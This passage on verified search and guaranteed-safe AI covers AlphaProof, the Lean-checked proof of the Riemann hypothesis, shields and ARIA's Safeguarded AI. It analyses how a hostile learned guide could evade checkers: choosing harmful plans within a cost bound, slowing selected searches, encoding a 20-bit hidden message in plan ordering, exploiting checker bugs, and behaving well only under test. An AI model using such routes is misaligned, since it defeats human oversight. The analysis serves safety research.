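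### What a neural heuristic would have to prove

A neural network outputs an estimate without a proof. If a network gave the value 2 for B, this would be a correct lower bound, since the true cost is 3. But the checker could not verify the bound without a proof, so the certificate for the whole search would be incomplete.

One solution is to expand B, which shows that its remaining cost is 3. On a large problem, expanding every state that only the network rules out would cancel most of the network's benefit. Focal search avoids this problem because it takes its lower bound f_min from a trusted heuristic. A certificate can use any cost bound, so in principle it could also prove the lower bound f_min and therefore the suboptimality bound C/f_min.

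A network could also supply part of the property for the certificate. If h is consistent, the pairs for which the cost so far plus h(s) is at least the bound satisfy the second and third conditions. They satisfy the first only if the estimate at the start state reaches the bound. Otherwise, the certificate must also include the states that A* has expanded, each paired with the cost the search found for it and all higher costs. A pseudo-Boolean constraint can represent a simple artificial neuron that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, so the proof language could describe a network of such neurons with whole-number weights. The difficult part would be proving that the network is consistent for every step in the state space. Ordinary training does not ensure this, and a single violation would invalidate the proof.

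The cost partitioning of Barral and colleagues looks more promising, because its estimates are valid lower bounds whatever the network outputs. A certificate would need to list how each action's cost is divided among the abstractions and prove the distances in each one, but it would not need any facts about the network. Mugdan and colleagues expect cost partitioning to need more sophisticated reasoning than their proof system offers, and leave it to future work.

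### AlphaProof

In mathematics, the proof is both the solution and the certificate. Lean is a language for writing mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof searches for Lean proofs. Each search state contains the statements still to prove and the available assumptions. Each search step applies a tactic, a short command that transforms the state, for example by splitting a claim into cases.

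A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. A version of the PUCT rule from the previous section determines where to search next. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, every part needs a proof, so the search favours the one that looks hardest. The possible tactics are unlimited, as are the thoughts in Tree of Thoughts, so the network samples only some of them, taking more samples at states that the search visits often.

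During its search, AlphaProof uses some convenient rules that would be unsound in a finished proof. For instance, when it tries to disprove a statement, it uses a private axiom that lets it conclude any claim from the claim's own negation, which would make every statement provable if finished proofs could use it. AlphaProof therefore passes each finished proof, together with the complete theorem, to the standard Lean program and checks that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms. A mistake by the network or in the search code can waste time, but it cannot get a false proof past this check.

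AlphaProof found more proofs when given more computing power. On past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips and 43.7% with 12 hours. It reached 58.3% by also training on variants of each problem, which took the equivalent of 500 days on one chip.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, after two to three days of such training for each. Several problems required an answer as well as a proof. A language model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

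### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Machine-written proofs have since become far larger. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 person-years and 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by AI in 11 days.

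On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

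| Question | How they checked |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools compared the proved theorem with a separate file containing only the statement |
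| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

Sutherland (2026) published the first results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the evening of the release. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorem depended only on the three axioms that AlphaProof's proofs may use. The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, did so in just over three minutes on 64. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports separate checks at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors.

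The checkers themselves could be wrong. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. In response, he built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Using several independent checkers also helps, because a proof that exploits a bug in one is unlikely to pass the others.

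None of these checks depends on how Claude found the proof.

### What Lean does not check

Lean's kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what its author intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena blog, 2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but its natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that made a theorem too easy to prove could go unnoticed.

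The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described its formal statement long before the proof existed, so nobody could have adapted the statement to suit the proof. The statement is also short. It requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part ½, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and it excludes the point 1, where the function is infinite.

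Other statements are much harder to check. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was included could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

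Automatic translation into formal statements is another source of error. Before the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof's translator produced a correct formal statement for 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems, and for only a third of the combinatorics problems among them. Hubert and colleagues note that a wrong translation is still useful for training because it is a valid formal problem. However, proving it does not solve the original problem. For the competition, experts wrote the formal statements by hand.

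A checked proof may also explain very little. With the help of AI models, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in conventional mathematical language to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. As of 22 November, the guide relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright, although Lean had already accepted the complete argument.

A checker also cannot ensure that a search finds a proof. AlphaProof did not solve either of the combinatorics problems at the 2024 Olympiad, even though both had solutions. Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove some statements, so a search could run forever without determining whether the statement is one of them.

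## Is learned guidance inside a checked search a model for safe AI?

In AlphaProof, a learned system whose workings nobody fully understands proposes steps, and a small program that people do understand decides which results to accept. Some researchers want to use this arrangement for AI systems that run power grids, drive cars or design medicines.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose adding three parts to safety-critical AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI itself can remain opaque. They count automated planners as an existing example, because these can produce plans that reach a goal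 and satisfy a formal safety condition.

They want proofs mainly because tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system that could recognise a test might also behave well only during tests.

### The argument in five premises

The case for letting a learned system suggest and a verified procedure decide rests on five premises:

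1. People can write what they want as a condition that a program can check.
2. The search uses a correct model of the world.
3. The guarantee holds for every possible behaviour of the learned part.
4. The learned part affects the world only through the channel that the checker controls.
5. The search and the checking are affordable.

If the first four are true, everything the system does meets the condition, no matter how capable the learned part is or what it aims at. The fifth determines whether anyone will use such a system.

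On a puzzle with known rules, focal search satisfies the first four. The condition is a cost of at most w·C*, the model is the successor function with its step costs, and the proof of the bound doesn't depend on the guide, which only orders states. This makes focal search convenient for studying how much such a guarantee protects the user when the guide is hostile, meaning that it ranks states in the worst way for the user.

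### A hostile guide inside focal search

Suppose a program plans routes for a fuel lorry, and its cost function measures only travel time. Three routes lead from the depot to the filling station, each with one junction.

| Route | Minutes to and from the junction | Total | Passes a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| School Lane | 20 + 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Ring road | 20 + 20 | 40 | No |
| River road | 25 + 23 | 48 | No |

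If the trusted heuristic is exact, the three junctions have f-values of 40, 40 and 48. With w = 1.2, the threshold is 48, so all three are eligible. A guide that favours the school route ranks the filling station first and the junction on School Lane second. The search expands the depot and that junction, then returns the route past the school. Since f_min is 40, the proven factor is 40/40 = 1. The search has correctly proved the hostile guide's route optimal, because the cost function leaves out the school.

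Lowering w to 1 rules out the river road, but the guide can still choose either of the other two routes. At w = 1.2, a one-minute penalty for School Lane does not rule it out, because its cost of 41 is still below the limit of 48; the penalty has to be more than 8 minutes. A rule in the successor function that bans fuel lorries from School Lane works for every w, but somebody has to think of the school in advance.

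The program can also break ties by a fixed rule, such as always returning the alphabetically first of the cheapest routes. The answer then depends only on the map, and the guide affects only the running time. The route might still pass a school, but the guide could not have caused that. However, the search would have to confirm that no equally cheap route comes earlier in the alphabet, which may use up much of the time that a good guide saves.

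The guide also affects how long the search takes. It can rank the goal last, so that the search expands every other eligible state first, and it can lead the search to states along poor paths that the search later has to correct. Alternating between the guided search and a trusted default search limits the total effort to about twice the default's. If the default takes an hour, a hostile guide can still turn a one-second search into a two-hour one, and it can do this for selected deliveries while leaving the others unaffected.

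A guide does not need a motive to cause this kind of trouble, as KataGo's errors about ring-shaped groups show.

### Writing down what we want

The forgotten school illustrates the main objection to the premise that people can state what they want as a checkable condition. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a harder example, a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One can replace harm with something easier to measure, but such substitutes often stop tracking harm once a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In the lorry example, travel time is a reasonable substitute for a good route until a hostile guide exploits the factors that travel time leaves out.

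They reply that useful conditions can be much narrower than "do no harm". A DNA synthesiser could refuse to make certain pathogens, and a computer could reject every login without the right credentials. The whole system is also sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, it is possible to define a collision between a car and a person, even though nobody can define exactly which camera images show a pedestrian.

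Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so this difficulty is not unique to theirs. That is fair, but it does not make the difficulty smaller. Some approaches also partly avoid it, because a human reviewer can reject a bad answer without formally defining what is wrong with it.

Recent experience with software supports both sides. Drawing on their work at a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that AI now writes proofs about programs so easily that the bottleneck has moved to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but does not feel much more confident in a system after hearing that it has been verified, because verified systems can still have bugs.

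A narrow specification can prevent particular disasters without being complete. But a hostile system can still cause any disaster the specification leaves out, so the value of the guarantee depends on how much of the danger the specification covers.

### Models of the world

Mathematics and puzzles are fully defined by their rules. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to obtain. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does, and so compares what some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

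Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Their answer is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

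(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% with ε = 0.000001 but only 37% with ε = 0.001. The value of ε must also hold for the steps the AI chooses, and a powerful search does not choose typical ones. A* tends to expand states whose cost the heuristic underestimates. Similarly, a planner that searches a flawed model for good outcomes tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates. An error rate measured on ordinary data can therefore be much too low.

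Another remedy is to allow for every behaviour within some range instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of those behaviours, which can make the system very cautious. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 1.7 seconds to stop when braking at 8 m/s², and a pedestrian running at 3 m/s covers about 5 metres in that time. A car that must be safe whatever pedestrians do would have to slow down whenever somebody was within about 5 metres of its path, which on a city street is most of the time.

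Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models must be possible too. But the AI's model could be a network that nobody can inspect. Causing harm may also require less knowledge than preventing it, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might try.

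Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can then dispute them, and a program can monitor for signs that they are false. Engineering gives some support to both sides. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers work with approximate models and generous safety margins, and do not prove that a bridge will stand in all circumstances.

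### Shields for any learner

Outside search and mathematics, small systems can already have a guarantee that holds whatever the learned part does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, called a shield, placed between a learning agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses with a safe one.

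Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. The agent tries to learn to operate the valve with the least energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

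A program computes the shield beforehand by treating the problem as a game in which the environment may choose any flow within those ranges. The game has 602 states, and the program finds every state from which the controller can keep the tank safe forever. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. If the valve opened at 94 litres, up to 6 litres could flow in before it could close again, filling the tank to its limit. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain in the three seconds after the valve closes.

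The proof is a short induction. The tank starts in a safe state, every allowed action leads to another safe state, and every safe state has at least one allowed action. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, so the tank stays safe during training and even with a hostile agent. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one, much as focal search takes the eligible state that the guide ranks highest.

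The shield has the same limits as focal search. Its specification does not mention energy, so a hostile agent can waste any amount of it. If the tank leaks 3 litres per second, the guarantee no longer holds, because the proof covers only flows within the assumed ranges.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a more recent system that generates the environment model from the code of a simulated grid world, so the user does not have to write or even read the model. In one test, an agent must cross slippery ground beside lava. In another, it must avoid an adversary, which the shield assumes plays as well as possible, so the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning evasion by trial and error. This approach is convenient for simulations because their code already contains the exact rules, but a real kitchen has no such code.

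On slippery ground, perfect safety may be impossible, so a shield can allow actions whose risk is up to a set limit. A hostile agent can then take small risks repeatedly. Suppose each step along the edge carries a 1% risk of slipping into the lava, stepping away is safe, and the shield allows any single action with a risk of up to 1%. An agent that stays on the edge for 100 steps has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of slipping in. To prevent this, the shield has to limit the agent's total risk over the whole run.

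Control engineers use a related design, the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. The monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer bring it to safety. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, where switching off the main controller at speed would be dangerous.

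Both designs need a safe action that is always available. A car can pull over and stop, and a valve can open or close. The safe action is much less clear for an AI that is running a company or halfway through negotiating a treaty, where doing nothing may also cause harm.

### Ways around the checker

The proofs for focal search and shields assume that the learned part can only submit a ranking or an action. But real programs run on physical hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. They cite a proposal for hardware with its own proofs, starting with simple sensors and memory chips and building up to whole computers. Those proofs would still rely on a correct model of the hardware's physics. The checker's own code can also contain bugs, as some of Lean's checkers did.

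The permitted output can also carry a hidden message. Suppose a delivery plan contains 20 pairs of errands, and the order within each pair does not affect the cost. There are then 2²⁰ (about a million) equally good plans, so a guide's choice among them can encode 20 bits. Seven such plans can leak a 128-bit encryption key to anyone who sees them and knows the code. A fixed rule for breaking ties, like the alphabetical one for lorry routes, closes this channel if it leaves only one possible plan.

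Mathematical proofs are easier to isolate because people can use a theorem without reading its proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI provers that interact only with a proof checker and learn only mathematics and computer science, so they never practise acting on the outside world.

The specification may be the most important way around the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest specifications and criticise proposed ones, which would save a lot of work. But an untrusted AI that writes the specification can influence what counts as acceptable. The verifier would then correctly prove that the system meets the wrong condition. People therefore have to review the specification as carefully as they would otherwise have reviewed the system's behaviour.

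A learned component inside the checker causes a similar problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one type of specification that is written in logic but uses neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define. The guarantee then depends on the networks' accuracy. If a network fails to recognise an injury, the verifier can approve a plan that causes one. This has the same effect as a learned goal test accepting a non-goal.

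### The cost of proof

Until recently, the most obvious objection was the labour required, since experts needed years to verify even a small program. Dalrymple and colleagues predicted in 2024 that AI could take over much of this work, and it has since done so for software.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. OpenNET's Russian-language report on the experiment, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. A compiled program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The proof checker Rocq can check all of these proofs, though they are too long for anyone to read in full.

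The project also shows one way to keep an AI from choosing its own specification. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB could cause a failure. A library that satisfies these statements may still compute wrong results. Claude also proved that one compression routine in the Linux kernel follows the published standard.

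Easy proofs are not enough to make verified systems competitive. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that verified software tools are welcome but cannot replace safety work on general AI, and that developers who use only verified systems would fall behind others. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the work happens only once. After somebody has written a good specification and built the verification tools, checking each new AI system against the specification should take much less work. Operators can also approve a system for a short period and verify it again before extending that period, which makes each proof smaller.

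*Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, proposes using the law to remove the competition. It compares general AI to medicines and argues that selling general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it to build a "gatekeeper", according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). This AI system would ensure that other AI agents stay within agreed limits during tasks such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

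ARIA has since decided not to fund a team dedicated to training specialised AI for the programme, and has moved the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the team no longer seemed worth funding because frontier models had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train their models with these tools. A proof has to cover every case, so it doesn't leave the gaps that a model can exploit to pass a set of tests.

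Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, also gives a political reason. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. As of September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a budget of £59 million and open funding for cybersecurity projects.

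This narrower aim has a good precedent. In an earlier US military research programme, formally verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Ammann wants to make such work possible for much larger systems by having AI do the difficult search for proofs and a small trusted checker verify them.

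The stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the lack of agreement between countries, so it does not show that the original plan was technically impossible. But it does mean giving up, for now, on the idea that all powerful AI would have to pass through a gatekeeper. Ammann also acknowledges that AI's benefit to this work still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, even though the tools should not require blind trust in it. This is consistent with the case of the hostile guide, which could not break the cost bound but could make the search slow and its results less useful.

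### Exact rules and open-ended action

How well the five premises hold depends mostly on the domain.

| Domain | What the checker establishes | Model of the world | What a hostile system could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The theorem follows from the axioms | Exact | Withhold a proof |
| Compiled code | No input up to 64 MB causes a failure | Rules of the processor, without hardware faults | Compute wrong results |
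| Route planning | The route costs at most w·C* | A map, which may be out of date | Choose a route with a harm the cost omits |
| Water tank with a shield | The level stays within its limits | Ranges for the flows | Waste energy |
| General assistant | Nothing comparable yet | Would have to include people and society | Cause any harm that nobody has specified |

In the first four rows, the arrangement is a sound model for safe AI if people choose the condition carefully and limit what the system can do outside it. In the last row, it is a research goal because the condition and the world model are missing, and better search does not supply them.

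An AI with broad abilities can still be restricted in how it acts. A company could let it change software only if each change comes with a proof, and could cap its spending. Each limit rules out certain disasters whatever the AI does, but together they do not make it safe in general. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such partial measures alongside testing and other methods. In their talk, the critics also support building verified tools. The two sides mainly disagree about how much of the danger will come from general AI that acts without verified limits, and whether governments could prevent its use.

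### Search learned inside the network

All these designs keep the search or the final check in a conventional program, but a network might also learn to search internally. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that training is likely to produce an internal general-purpose search, which can take any of a wide range of goals and find a plan for it. He reasons that one search routine for many goals needs fewer parameters than a separate solution for each, and that training tends to find compact solutions that work in many situations.

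In Wentworth's account, such a search would first solve a simplified version of the problem, then use the result to break the rest into smaller problems, because trying plans at random and discarding the bad ones takes too much time and memory. Pattern databases also get their estimates by solving simplified problems, and a person planning a journey does something similar when they ignore obstacles and use the straight-line distance as a quick estimate. These methods work for many different goals, so a network that had learned them could apply them to a goal its developers never intended.

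It is uncertain whether current networks do this. *Searching for Search* points out that researchers lack a clear definition of search that covers everything a network might learn, and have little idea which algorithms to expect. A network could instead contain many specialised rules of thumb that together look like planning.

If a network searches internally, it has no separate OPEN list, successor function or goal test that a programmer could replace with a verified one. The goal is also encoded somewhere in the weights. The theorems about A*, focal search and Levin tree search do not apply, because nobody can show that the network carries out the steps their proofs assume.

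A separate checker's guarantee still holds when the network searches internally, but internal search makes a hostile guide more plausible. A network with its own goal could consistently choose whichever acceptable plan serves that goal. If an agent acted directly, without a checker, even the cost bound would not limit it.

One possible response is to extract what the network has learned and verify that instead. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes what it calls a toy example, in which an automated method turned a network that had learned to add numbers into a Python program. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this method will be easier than theirs in general, because a skilled policy may be far more complicated than the world it acts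 in. For example, the rules of chess are short, but nobody has written a comparably short and readable program that plays chess well.
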